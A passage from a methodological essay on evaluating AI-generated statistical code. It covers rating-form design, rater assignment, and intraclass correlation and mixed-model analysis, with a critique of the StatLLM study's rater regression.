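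Llama was the least concise because it often offered several solutions to the same problem. Song's group suggest that this also raised its score for correct output, since each extra solution was another chance to include the right answer. This may not help users, though. In the chemical-leak example, a program that printed odds ratios of both 2.0 and 0.5 would contain the correct result, but a reader who didn't already know the answer would have to guess which was right.

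The paper makes twenty comparisons at the 5% level without adjusting for their number, so about one would be significant by chance even if the models were identical. Two of the seven significant differences, GPT-4's lead on item 1 and Llama's on item 8, have intervals that only just exclude zero. On the other hand, the intervals for the total scores are about as wide as they would be if each model had worked on different tasks. All three had the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would probably have been more precise. The lack of a significant difference in total scores is therefore weaker evidence of equality than it seems.

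In line with the low scores for conciseness, the code raters complained about unnecessary steps and overcomplicated procedures, particularly from Llama. They also found options that were incompatible with the chosen procedure and a few programs based on a complete misunderstanding of the problem. Some failures in the logs had more to do with the data than with the code. For example, PROC LOGISTIC sometimes received variables of the wrong type, and some data had not been fully imported. A low score for executability can therefore reflect the researchers' set-up as well as the model's programming.

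A repeat of the study with current models would probably find far fewer crashes, though silent errors could remain common, as they did in Necula's experiment with retries. If almost every program ran, nearly every executability score would be 10, and the study would depend on the code raters and output raters to separate good programs from bad. The missing reference output would then be a more serious problem than it was in the original study, where many of the bad programs crashed and so were easy to identify.

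### The public dataset and later versions

The researchers released the material as an open dataset called StatLLM. It contains the task descriptions, the data, code for loading the data into SAS, the reference solutions and the 621 programs. Each program has four scores, one for each part of the form and one for the total. In *RELISH*, a paper on predicting numbers from text, Su and Lease (2026) used these ratings to test whether a language model's internal representations can predict the quality of code.

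The release omits the scores for individual items and raters, so an outsider can't look up how a program did on item 8 or find the programs on which the three raters disagreed. An output score of 11 might mean a wrong answer in a tidy table, or a correct answer that was slightly incomplete and wordy.

Anyone with SAS can use the release to count the silent errors directly. The logs and printed results are not included, but users can load a dataset, run the reference solution and the model's program, and compare the numbers. The programs with 10 points for executability would be a sensible place to start. Those with high output scores are as worth checking as those with low ones, because they would include any silent errors the raters missed.

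The study's results still come from the preprint that Song and colleagues posted in February 2025, which had not been replaced by January 2026. In November 2026, the website of VT-SAIL, the Virginia Tech laboratory behind the study, still listed the paper as a revision submitted to the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society Series C*. The abstract of the first author's dissertation, *Statistical Methods for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Models* (Song, 2025), gives the same conclusion, that the code often looks correct but sometimes fails on harder tasks or doesn't run properly.

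## Writing the rating form

A middling score on the SAS form's item for correct output could mean a wrong number or a missing detail, and no statistical method can be used to tell which afterwards. The people who write the form have to separate such cases beforehand. They need to list the errors that would spoil the analysis, write an item for each, choose a scale, write its anchors (descriptions of what earns each score) and decide what the raters will see. Then they should try the form on a few programs and revise it.

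### Start with the errors

Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, built a rating form for the work of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. They began with the reasons people had given for preferring one piece of AI-written software to another. Of these reasons, 58.5% mentioned whether the requested functions were there, 33.8% whether the software ran, and only 10.8% whether its data could be trusted. Experts then settled on 11 qualities to rate, and weighted each by how much a defect in it would affect the user rather than by how often people had mentioned it.

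Statistical code needs the same caution, because people mention the faults they notice, and silent errors mostly go unnoticed. Audits against known answers, like those by Yan's and Wu's groups, are a better source than complaints. For the chemical-leak study, the list might include:

- the wrong rows, for example because of a strict inequality or missing values;
- the wrong outcome level, so that the odds ratio describes staying well;
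- the wrong comparison group for the exposure;
- a variable in the model that the plan excluded;
- a number that the program treats as a category, or the reverse.

Reading through a finished form can expose bad items but not missing ones, as Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*. To find omissions, experts have to work out the requirements independently. Two statisticians could each list the requirements before either sees a draft.

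### One observable fact per item

The SAS form's item about "necessary and correct" results combines two questions. In the chemical-leak example, Program D printed the right odds ratio without a confidence interval, so its output was correct but incomplete. Program B printed everything it should have, but its odds ratio was inverted. A rater who gives half marks for meeting half of the item would give both programs a 3.

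Splitting the item helps. One new item can cover whether the output includes an odds ratio for exposure and a confidence interval. The other could be "Is the odds ratio right?", but a rater without the answer would have to guess or redo the analysis. It is better to use something the rater can look up, such as which response level the program modelled:

| Part of the item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the model estimate the probability of illness (Y = 1)? |
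| Answers | Yes / No / Cannot tell |
| Evidence | Copy the line from the log or the output that names the modelled level. |
| Rule | Accept any method of choosing the level. Ignore the size of the odds ratio and the style of the code. |

Program B fails this item even if the rater has never heard of the SAS default, because the line the rater has to copy shows Y = 0. Raters can answer "Cannot tell" when the log is missing, so a missing log doesn't count as a fault in the program. The item covers only one error, so a program that passes could still have used the wrong rows. The other errors on the list need their own items.

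*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) used yes-or-no items for 284 software tasks, each item a self-contained statement of a single fact. Tasks had an average of 10.5 to 17.4 items, depending on the type of work. Three experts reviewed the items, and the team removed any that at least two considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. Human and model graders agreed closely on a sample of 200 gradings, with a kappa between 0.78 and 0.88 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1). The team credits the narrow items for similarly high agreement between different model judges, but didn't test broader items for comparison.

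Even these items needed extra rules. The judge must answer "no" if any part of a multi-part item is missing. If an item gives examples after "such as", one of them is enough. These rules prevent disputes, but a "no" on a three-part item still doesn't show which part failed.

Negatively worded items are riskier. An example item in the judge's instructions is the statement that the new code does not introduce a dependency on "unsafe" code, a feature of the Rust language that switches off some safety checks. The judge must answer "yes" if the code does introduce this dependency, and the scoring software later reverses the answer. A human rater could easily take "yes" to mean that the statement is true. A plain question, such as "Does the program add unsafe code?", avoids the problem.

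### Choosing a scale and writing anchors

Yes/no answers suit questions of fact, such as whether the modelled outcome is illness rather than staying well. A score of 3 out of 5 would make no sense for that question. Readability is a matter of degree, so a longer scale is reasonable if raters know what each point means.

The SAS form's agree/disagree scale doesn't define what a middle score means. One rater might give a 3 to code that is half right, another to code that looks right but that they feel unsure about, and a third to excellent code with one irritating flaw. They would then score the same code differently even if they had noticed the same things.

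Here is the form's readability item, that the code is well organised and easy to follow, rewritten with an anchor for each point:

| Score | What a statistician new to the program can do from the code alone |
|---|---|
| 5 | Name the dataset, the outcome, the predictors and the purpose of every step after one reading |
| 4 | Do the same, but only after rereading one step |
| 3 | Do the same, but only after tracing one variable or dataset back to where the program created it |
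| 2 | Do the same, but only after tracing several variables or datasets |
| 1 | Cannot work out which data or variables the final model uses |

The instructions should add that a wrong analysis can get a 5. Program B would rightly get a 5 because its two-line model is perfectly easy to read.

Psychologists call this a behaviourally anchored scale. Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall introduced the method in 1963 for rating nurses. One group wrote examples of good and bad performance, and a second group matched each example to the quality they thought it illustrated. Examples that the second group couldn't place consistently were no use as anchors. The same test works for code: if colleagues think "tracing a variable back" describes correctness when it was written for another quality, the anchor needs rewriting.

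Anchors can't help raters distinguish between programs that are equally readable. The short programs in the SAS study averaged close to 5 for readability, and nearly all of them would probably score 5 on the new scale, so a yes/no item would be enough for programs like these.

Anchors don't guarantee agreement either. Shi and colleagues defined scores of 0, 1 and 2 for each quality and revised the definitions after comparing independent ratings. On 56 pieces of software, kappa between two human raters was 0.622 for whether the code ran, 0.303 for whether it met the requirements, and 0.000 for readability. The zero may be partly because kappa can be very low when almost everything gets the same grade. If so, the readability scale was of little use for distinguishing good software from bad.

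### Checklists and global ratings

Medical educators have long compared narrow items with overall judgements. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), an examiner watches candidates perform set tasks and scores them using a checklist of steps, a global rating of the whole performance, or both. The evidence doesn't always favour the checklist, even though it looks more objective.

Global ratings did better than a checklist in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, which compared three scoring formats for 144 people on a certified course. The checklist had poor reliability. Scores on a knowledge test, which 142 of the participants took, correlated at 0.27 with the global ratings and 0.24 with a nine-item competency scale. Their correlation with the checklist was only 0.14 and was not statistically significant. All three correlations are weak, and in a group of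 this size the gap between 0.27 and 0.14 could be due to chance, so the checklist's poor reliability is the stronger argument against it.

*Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* found the opposite in a study of 45 physicians performing ultrasound scans of the heart. Both formats distinguished between levels of expertise, but the checklist was more reliable. Its items used five-point scales instead of the usual yes or no, and the researchers suggest that this explains why it performed well. If so, some studies that seem to compare checklists with global ratings may really be comparing two-point scales with longer ones. The scans were also all done on one healthy person under standardised conditions. For real patients, the researchers saw an advantage in global ratings, which take less time and so allow more cases and raters.

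The order of scoring complicates these comparisons. In *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (Read, Bell and colleagues, 2015), 12 raters watched videos of 12 students at four stations, with tasks that included haltering a cow and suturing skin. Every rater scored every student, but they always completed the checklist before the global scale, so their overall judgement could draw on the steps they had just ticked.

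Clinical checklists mostly record whether a candidate performed each step, and the panel writing one may leave out something that an experienced examiner would notice. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* makes the related criticism that checklists often fail to show why a candidate did badly. A form for statistical code can have the same gaps. A program might fit the right model, print the right tables and check the assumptions, but still not answer the question that was asked.

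A sensible form has narrow items for known errors and one global item at the end, such as "Would you use this result without changing the program?" A space for comments lets raters report faults that no item covers. If the global judgement is meant to be independent of the checklist, different raters have to give it.

### Agreement and accuracy in studies of code

Sun, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *PrismaCoder*, using AI-written programs that draw charts and web pages. They asked 20 people to score 100 examples, some with one overall mark and others with a list of specific criteria for each example. Three language models scored the same examples both ways.

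The criteria made the models' scores agree much more closely with people's. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, rose from 0.30–0.51 with direct scoring to 0.86–0.92 with the criteria, depending on the model. The models' and people's rankings of the examples also became more similar, though the improvement was smaller. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, rose from 0.28–0.44 to 0.64–0.67.

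This is a large gain in agreement, but it doesn't show that the scores became more accurate, because the people and the models used the same criteria. If a list for logistic regression left out the outcome level, everyone could tick every item for Program B and agree perfectly.

One of the team's own examples shows how narrow items can both find a fault and exaggerate it. A model had to reproduce a web page, and its version placed the footer on top of a button. All five checks of the code passed. A model judge giving one overall mark noticed the footer but still awarded 78 out of 100. Five separate checks of the page's appearance produced a score of only 0.18 out of 1. But the misplaced footer caused three of the four failures, and the fourth was about the shape of the buttons' corners. Had the footer been in the right place, the score would have been

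(1.0 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.8) / 4.4 ≈ 0.80,

where the numbers on top are the weights of the checks the page would have passed, and 4.4 is the total weight. A form for statistical code could do the same if three items all depended on the outcome level. Whoever writes it should ask, for each error on the list, how many items would fail.

Sun and colleagues also have some indirect evidence about accuracy. They trained two versions of the same model, one on examples chosen by overall marks and the other on an equal number chosen with the criteria. The second version did better on every benchmark, by as much as 24 points on one charting format but by less than a point on one test of web pages. So the criteria probably picked out better examples, at least for some kinds of work. Even so, the team added an overall score back for tasks such as reproducing an interface, because the judge could spot some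 mismatches only by seeing the whole page beside the original.

The choice of items can matter more than the person or model applying them. Gerek and colleagues had an AI agent read a software project and write a checklist for each task, with a median of ten yes/no criteria. A second model used the checklists to score patches (proposed code changes). When the second model scored the same patches five times with the same checklists, the standard deviation was 0.0200 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the agent wrote new checklists for the same tasks, it was 0.0814, about four times as large. The ranking of patches within a task also changed more, with a Kendall's tau of 0.73 to 0.75 between checklists and 0.96 between repeated judgements.

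A rating study that uses only one form can't detect how scores vary with the team that writes the form. Its raters may agree closely even though another competent team's form would have produced different scores. The effect may be larger or smaller for forms written by statisticians, but this is easy to check. Two teams can write forms separately from the same task descriptions, and raters can score a sample of programs with both.

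The new checklists made less difference to how well the scores separated working patches from failing ones on average. With each of three sets, a patch that passed the project's tests had an 82% to 84% chance of outscoring one that failed. But one patch scored 0.943 even though it contained a malformed line that stopped the software from loading.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of narrower items on accuracy. To measure it, researchers could take programs with known results, give half the raters a broad form and half a narrow one, and count how many of the wrong programs each group finds. Until someone does that, it is safer to claim that narrow items improve agreement, and that they improve accuracy when they cover the errors the programs contain.

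### Neat code and the halo effect

A rater who likes one aspect of a program may become more generous about the rest. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920, after finding that army officers who rated a man highly on one quality tended to rate him highly on others. Clear names, consistent spacing and helpful comments could raise a program's score for correctness, although none of them affects the odds ratio it calculates.

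High correlations between items are a warning sign that raters formed one impression and applied it to everything, but they don't prove it. In the emergency care study, the global ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with the nine-item competency scale, but that may be because good candidates really were good at most things. We can't tell from the SAS study either, because the same three people scored correctness and readability, and the public data lack item scores.

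An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would take some correct programs and some incorrect ones, prepare a tidy and an untidy version of each with identical results, and give the two versions to different raters. The tidy versions of the incorrect programs should score lower for correctness than the untidy versions if tidy code simply makes errors easier to find, and higher if there is a halo effect.

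Several precautions are easy to take. Researchers can run every program through the same code formatter before anyone judges correctness, or have different people rate style. Asking for evidence also helps, since a rater who has to copy out the modelled level can't answer from a general impression. Raghavendra and colleagues told their model judge to check only whether each statement was true of the solution, and not to form its own view of the solution's quality. Researchers could give human raters the same instruction.

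### Whether to show a reference solution

Raters need the task exactly as the model received it, to avoid repeating the mistake in the first Eurostat scoring. They also need the evidence each item calls for. Shi and colleagues decided this separately for each of their 11 qualities. Raters could judge seven from the code, but had to run the software or look at what it displayed to judge the other four. Gerek and colleagues hid each criterion's weight from their judge so that the criterion's importance couldn't influence the answer.

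Whether to include a reference solution is a harder choice. It makes deviations easy to see, such as the missing `class` line in the copper task, but it can also make every deviation look like a mistake.

Gerek and colleagues describe a case where the comparison was automatic. The task was to stop Django, a framework for building websites, from crashing when a user entered a year outside the valid range. The reference solution returned the text "0-0-0", and the test required exactly that text, although it was not in the task description. All 15 AI-written patches failed the test, although 13 handled the error in another reasonable way. Nine of the 15 got full marks on the checklist, whose author had not seen the reference solution.

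A statistician with only one reference program could make the same mistake, for instance by marking down a program for estimating missing values when the reference drops the rows that contain them.

Hiding the reference doesn't entirely solve the problem. The agent that wrote the checklists was given only the number of lines the reference changed, but working patches that resembled the reference still tended to score higher. They had an 87% chance of outscoring a failing patch, compared with 76% for working patches that were written differently. The checklists may have been too specific, or some of the solutions may have been in the agent's training data.

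References can also be wrong, and raters who trust one will repeat its errors. The original eye analysis treated a patient's two eyes as independent. A rater who used that analysis as the standard would accept this error and might mark down a program that corrected it.

As a compromise, raters can complete the form twice, first without the reference and then with it. The researchers keep both sets of answers, so they can see what the reference helped raters to find and which programs lost marks because of it. For each difference from the reference, the rater should say whether it is an error, a defensible alternative or impossible to classify. The people who prepare the reference can list alternatives they would accept, such as another way of handling missing values. Output raters should get the reference tables as well as any code.

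### Trying the form out and revising it

Before the main study, a few raters should independently use the form on a small set of programs. Shi and colleagues had two people score each piece of software and write down their reasons. The team compared the scores and reasons, rewrote unclear anchors, and repeated the process. A third person then reviewed the software and both sets of ratings and set the final reference scores.

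The raters' reasons are as useful as their scores. Two raters may both give a program 4 for readability, one because of a confusing variable name and the other because of a statistical mistake. Their scores would agree even though the second rater wasn't rating readability.

The trial set should include programs with known silent errors. Without them, the team can only find out whether raters agree. If nobody catches a known error, the cause may be the item, the materials or the raters' knowledge. Adding the log, or asking raters to copy out a particular line, will show whether the materials were the cause.

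Deleting every item on which raters disagree would raise the study's agreement but could remove the most important questions. In the form by Shi and colleagues, meeting the requirements had a kappa of only 0.303 between the human raters, yet the experts had given it more weight than any other quality. An item like that needs to be split, or raters need better evidence to judge it. Deletion makes sense when an item covers something that doesn't matter or that another item already covers.

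Once the wording is final, the raters should start on programs they haven't seen. They have already discussed the trial programs and know some of the answers, so including scores from the trial would make agreement look better than it is. If the team changes an item during the main study, it has to collect new ratings on that item for every program already scored.

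## Assigning raters and separating the sources of disagreement

A program may get a low score because it is bad, because its rater is strict, or because that rater reacted to something nobody else noticed. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only if they plan which raters score which programs and keep every score.

### Choosing and training the raters

Raters need to know the analyses as well as the language. Someone who writes SAS every day to produce summary tables may not see why the number of injections doesn't belong in the eye-disease regression. Nobody should rate programs for a task whose reference solution they wrote, since they are likely to favour their own approach. Recruiting from more than one department also helps, because close colleagues may share the same habits and blind spots.

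In training, raters usually score the same few examples, compare their answers and discuss the differences. In *Clinical practice guidelines for the treatment of squamous cell carcinoma*, two reviewers repeated this process until their intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of reliability derived below, reached 0.75, before the formal evaluation began.

A threshold like this is a sensible test of readiness, but raters can learn to agree with each other without learning to rate accurately. *Teaching raters to see*, a pilot of a training programme in health professions education, reports an ICC of 0.81 among the raters but only 0.62 between their ratings and an expert's. The pilot was small and its confidence intervals were wide, so the gap could be due to chance.

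Raters may also drift, gradually changing how they apply the scale. For *Development of the Observation Schedule for Children with Autism–Anxiety, Behaviour and Parenting*, researchers who coded videos of families met about once a month to prevent this, and kept the training videos out of the reliability sample. In a study of code, such meetings should cover only programs that everyone has already scored, so that the scores remain independent.

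### Hidden names, random order and first scores

Raters who know which language model wrote a program may let the model's reputation influence their scores. The order of programs also matters, because a mediocre program can look good after a terrible one and raters get tired. In *StatLLM*, Song and colleagues report that they hid the models' names, shuffled their answers and randomised the sequence of tasks.

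According to the main paper, Song and colleagues shuffled the answers once for each task, so all three raters saw them in the same order. If an answer seemed worse because it followed an excellent one, it would have seemed worse to all three, and this shared bias would have counted as agreement. Shuffling them separately for each rater would have avoided this.

Showing raters several answers to the same task together can help them notice errors, but it can also mislead them. A rater who sees odds ratios of 2.0 and 0.5 side by side will probably check which is right. But if two language models make the same mistake, as happened with the estimate of 5.075, the one correct answer looks like the odd one out. Raters could first score each answer separately, then compare the answers and record any changes as a second score.

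Researchers should save the raters' first scores before any discussion. They can reconcile differences later to produce a final score, but they have to calculate agreement from the first scores. Suppose two raters give Program B, with its inverted odds ratio, a 5 for correctness, and a third remembers the SAS default and gives it a 1. If a coordinator gets the third rater to match the other two, agreement rises but the only correct score is lost.

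It is therefore worth finding out why a rater differs from the others before retraining them. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), three experts scored AI-written answers to questions about software projects. Their agreement on correctness looked good (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.837). Two of the experts ranked the answers almost identically (correlation = 0.917), but the third's correlations with them were only 0.680 and 0.668. The paper attributes this to an idiosyncratic rating style, which may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the third expert had noticed errors that the other two missed. Only the experts' reasons for their scores could distinguish between these explanations.

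### Who scores which programs

In a crossed design, every rater scores every program, while in a nested design, each rater scores a separate batch. With three raters and 600 programs, a crossed design requires 1,800 scores per item instead of 600, but it lets researchers compare the raters on the same programs.

Nested batches don't allow this comparison. If one rater's programs average 4.2 and another's 3.6, the second rater may be stricter or may have had worse programs. Random allocation keeps the batches similar, so overall averages are still usable, but an individual program's score depends on which rater scored it. The worst arrangement is to assign each rater the work of one language model, because differences in the raters' severity would then look like differences between the models.

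Partial overlap is a good compromise. In the autism study, two of four raters coded each of 83 observations and a third rater coded 23 of them, which made 189 codings. *Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* gives guidance for such incomplete designs, which earlier guidelines left out. The overlaps need to connect all the raters, directly or through other raters, or the researchers can't put the raters on a common scale.

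The SAS study used different raters for each part of the form, and each rater scored their part for every program. Its data can show whether one of the three output raters was harsher than the other two. If all three were harsh, the output scores would be too low, and there would be no way to detect this from the study's design.

### Splitting a score into its sources

For a crossed design, statisticians write each score as a sum:

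score = mean + program + rater + remainder.

The mean is the average of all scores. The program term is how far above or below that average raters in general score a program. The rater term is how lenient or severe one rater is across all programs. The remainder is everything else, such as one rater's objection to a particular program or a lapse in attention. If each rater scores each program only once, such an objection can't be separated from a lapse.

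If the terms are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up. Call them P for programs, R for raters and E for the remainder, so that the variance of a single score is P + R + E. Now let two randomly chosen raters score the same program. Their scores have only the mean and the program term in common, so the covariance between them is P. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation we should expect between two raters:

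ICC for absolute agreement = P / (P + R + E).

Severity doesn't matter if the scores are only needed to rank programs, because subtracting a point from everything leaves the order unchanged. Dropping R gives

ICC for consistency = P / (P + E).

The chemical-leak programs show the difference. Here are their scores for correct results, with Rater 3 one point stricter than the others:

| Program | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
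|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

The usual estimates come from three quantities called mean squares, whose formulas Mondal, Candel and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models*, set out in full. For programs, the mean square is the number of raters times the variance of the program averages, or 3 × 2 = 6. For raters, it is the number of programs times the variance of the rater averages, or 4 × 1/3 = 4/3. The mean square for the remainder is 0, because the program and rater averages predict every score exactly. Then

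- E = 0;
- P = (6 − 0) / 3 = 2;
- R = (4/3 − 0) / 4 = 1/3.

The ICC for consistency is 2/2 = 1, and the ICC for absolute agreement is 2 / (2 + 1/3) ≈ 0.86. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both, because a consistency value clearly above the agreement value is a sign of systematic differences between raters.

The choice between consistency and absolute agreement depends on how researchers will use the scores. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes this point about picking photographs. If researchers want the two best programs, consistency is enough. If they accept every program with a score of at least 4, they need absolute agreement, because Raters 1 and 2 would accept Program D and Rater 3 would reject it.

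### One rater or an average of several

Studies often average several raters' scores. The program term is the same in each score, so averaging leaves P unchanged, but it divides R and E by the number of raters, k. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass correlations*, distinguished six forms of the ICC, and Kenneth McGraw and S. P. Wong published a longer list in 1996. These four apply to crossed designs:

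| Form | Formula | McGraw and Wong | Shrout and Fleiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, one rater | P / (P + R + E) | ICC(A,1) | ICC(2,1) |
| Agreement, average of k | P / (P + (R + E)/k) | ICC(A,k) | ICC(2,k) |
| Consistency, one rater | P / (P + E) | ICC(C,1) | ICC(3,1) |
| Consistency, average of k | P / (P + E/k) | ICC(C,k) | ICC(3,k) |

The other two forms on the 1979 list, ICC(1,1) and ICC(1,k), are for studies in which different people rate each program. Rater severity then can't be separated from the remainder, so it counts as error. ICC(C,k) is also called Cronbach's alpha.

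Suppose programs and the remainder each have a variance of 1, and all raters are equally strict. One rater's reliability is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50. With three raters, the remainder's variance falls to 1/3, and the reliability of their average is 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75. The general rule, known as the Spearman–Brown formula, is

reliability of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC),

where ICC is the value for one rater.

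| Raters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of their average | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

The first extra raters help most, and raising reliability from 0.75 to 0.90 takes six more. These numbers are realistic. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), three people scored AI-written interpretations of text, and the single-rater ICCs for the three criteria ranged from 0.492 to 0.545. The formula gives reliabilities of 0.74 to 0.78 for the three raters' average scores.

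Both values are legitimate. The value for the average describes the scores that a study with three raters analyses, while the value for one rater is a better guide to reviews at work, where a single colleague usually checks a program. A paper that reports only "ICC = 0.75" could mean either. Koo and Li (2016), who count ten forms of the ICC in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, ask researchers to name the one they used. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, a study of doctors' treatment decisions, avoided the problem by calculating all four forms in the table.

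It is better to report an ICC as a number with its confidence interval than as a verbal label, because papers define the labels differently. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* gives Koo and Li's scale, on which values from 0.5 to 0.75 are moderate and those from 0.75 to 0.9 are good. In the study of cancer guidelines, values from 0.6 to 0.74 counted as good. An ICC of 0.62 is therefore moderate on the first scale and good on the second.

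That interval may be wide. Mondal's group calculated how many subjects (here, programs) a reliability study needs. With five raters, a true single-rater agreement ICC of 0.7 and only small differences in severity, a study needs between 53 and about 185 programs to get a 95% confidence interval with an expected width below 0.2, depending on how the interval is calculated. With ten raters, the range falls to about 42 to 58.

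Extra programs can't always make up for having few raters. If the variance in severity is twice that of the remainder, the interval is still more than 0.4 wide with five raters and an unlimited number of programs, because five people are too few to show how much statisticians in general differ in severity. Many studies of code have many programs but few raters, including the SAS study, which had 621 programs but three raters for each part of the form.

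### Two extensions

Scores vary not only between programs and raters but also because items differ, some tasks are harder than others, and the same rater may give a different score next month. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory in the 1960s and 1970s to estimate all these variances together and predict how reliable the scores would be under a different study design.

The prediction is useful for planning. Suppose that programs and the remainder each have a variance of 1, as in the earlier case, and that a study can afford 600 scores per language model. If three raters score each of 200 programs, the variance of the model's average score is 1/200 + 1/600 ≈ 0.0067. If one rater scores each of 600 programs, the variance halves to 1/600 + 1/600 ≈ 0.0033. A study that compares language models should therefore spread its raters over more programs, with enough overlap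 to measure agreement, while one that needs a dependable verdict on each program should use several raters per program.

Many-facet Rasch models, which John Michael Linacre introduced in 1989, are designed for ordered scores and can adjust for severity. For each step up the scale, the model assumes that

log(probability of score x / probability of score x − 1) = program quality − item difficulty − rater severity − difficulty of step x.

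A program that got a 3 from a severe rater can end up with a higher adjusted score than one that got a 3 from a lenient rater. The adjustment is especially useful in partly nested designs, where some programs happen to get stricter raters than others. The software also flags raters whose scores don't fit the general pattern. As with the third expert in *DeepRepoQA*, a flagged rater may be careless or may be the only one who spotted an error. If every rater misses the error, the adjusted score will be just as wrong as the original.

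### What the SAS study's rater analysis measured

Song and colleagues concluded that their nine raters were highly consistent. They fitted a regression to all 18,630 scores, with terms for the language model, the item and the rater. The variance between raters was 0.0014, and the residual variance was 2.8027. After adjusting for the items, the raters' averages therefore differed by only a few hundredths of a point, so the raters were about equally strict.

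Equal strictness is not the same as agreement about particular programs. The regression has no program term, so its residual mixes real differences between programs with disagreements between raters. This invented example shows why that matters:

| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Rater 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Rater 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

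All three raters give an average score of 3, so the variance between raters is zero. Yet any two of them agree on only two of the four programs, and the correlation between their scores is zero. The mean squares for programs and for the remainder are both 5.33. Their difference is zero, so the ICC is also zero.

Now suppose that all three raters had given 5, 5, 1 and 1. The ICC would be 1, meaning perfect agreement. A regression without a program term would estimate a rater variance of 0 and a residual variance of 48/11 ≈ 4.36, the same as for the earlier ratings, which showed no agreement.

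Reconciliation could also hide the disagreement. If a quality controller replaced each score in the table with the majority score, all three raters would have 5, 1, 1 and 1, and the ICC would rise from 0 to 1. The SAS study's controllers resolved inconsistencies before the analysis, so even a correct ICC based on the final scores could overstate how well the raters originally agreed.

A clinical trial shows the same distinction. In *Video feedback compared to treatment as usual in families*, the variance between raters was 22.973, which the researchers call practically negligible, and the residual variance was 139.739. The ICC was only 0.461, and it would have risen only to 0.499 if all raters had been equally severe, because about half of the remaining variation was noise. The researchers could see this because their analysis included a term for the families.

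### How well the SAS raters may have agreed

The published standard deviations allow a rough estimate of the SAS raters' agreement. For each part, dividing the standard deviation by the number of items and squaring the result gives the variance of the programs' average item scores, which is 0.07 for code quality, 4.89 for executability and 4.40 for output. The average of these variances, weighted by the number of scores in each part, is 2.33.

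That leaves 2.80 − 2.33 = 0.47 for all the variation within programs, including differences between items as well as between raters. Even if all of it came from the raters, the variance due to disagreement would be about 0.47 × 3/2 ≈ 0.71, where the factor of 3/2 corrects for having only three raters per program. The single-rater ICC for all items pooled would then be

1 − 0.71 / 2.80 ≈ 0.75.

Since some of the variation must come from the items, the true value was probably higher. The claim of consistency may well be right for the pooled final scores, but the rater variance of 0.0014 doesn't prove it.

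Much of this agreement comes from crashes without output, however, for which the form left the log and output raters no choice but zero. Suppose that raters could barely agree on item 8, correct results, for the programs that ran, with a program variance of 0.25 and a remainder of 0.75. The ICC for those programs would be 0.25. Now add the crashes, using the earlier rough figures of 61% of programs running and an average of 4.4 among them:

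- program variance: 0.61 × 0.25 + 0.61 × 0.39 × 4.4² ≈ 4.76;
- remainder: 0.61 × 0.75 ≈ 0.46;
- ICC: 4.76 / (4.76 + 0.46) ≈ 0.91.

The raters have become no better at recognising a wrong result. An ICC for silent errors should therefore include only the programs that ran.

The pooled figure also doesn't show how well the code raters agreed. They gave nearly every program close to full marks, so the averages varied little, and even small disagreements could have produced a low ICC for code quality.

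### Why GPT-4's lead became significant

Leaving out the program term also affected the comparison of language models. In the analysis of total scores, GPT-4 scored 0.607 points out of 50 higher than GPT-3.5, which was not a significant difference (95% confidence interval −1.59 to 2.73). The difference was the same in the rater regression, at 0.0607 points on each of ten items, but there it was reported as significant.

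The standard error explains the change. The regression gives 0.0300, which is what the formula for independent scores produces:

√(2 × 2.8027 / 6,210) ≈ 0.0300.

Each language model received 6,210 scores, but these came from only 207 programs, with 30 scores each. Scores for the same program tend to rise and fall together. For example, a crash without output sets 15 of that program's 30 scores to zero. Treating such repeated measurements as independent evidence is called pseudo-replication.

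The analysis of totals used one number per program, which avoided this mistake. Its confidence interval implies a standard error of about 1.10 points, or 0.11 per item, nearly four times as large as in the rater regression. GPT-4's lead was about half a standard error in this analysis, compared with about two in the rater regression. Song's team didn't base their overall conclusion on the significant result, and correctly reported that no model was clearly better in total. But a reader who looked only at the rater regression would wrongly conclude that GPT-4 was clearly better.

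### The model to fit and the data it needs

The repair is small. Song and colleagues used lme4, an R package for regressions with several sources of variation. For item 8, the following call would do, where `llm` is the language model and every program has its own identifier:

```
lmer(score ~ llm + (1 | task) + (1 | program) + (1 | rater),
     data = item8)
```

The task term captures difficulty that affects all three language models, and the program term captures what is particular to one answer. The rater term measures severity, as before. Whatever is left is mostly disagreement about individual programs. The ICC for absolute agreement between single raters is then

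(task + program) / (task + program + rater + remainder),

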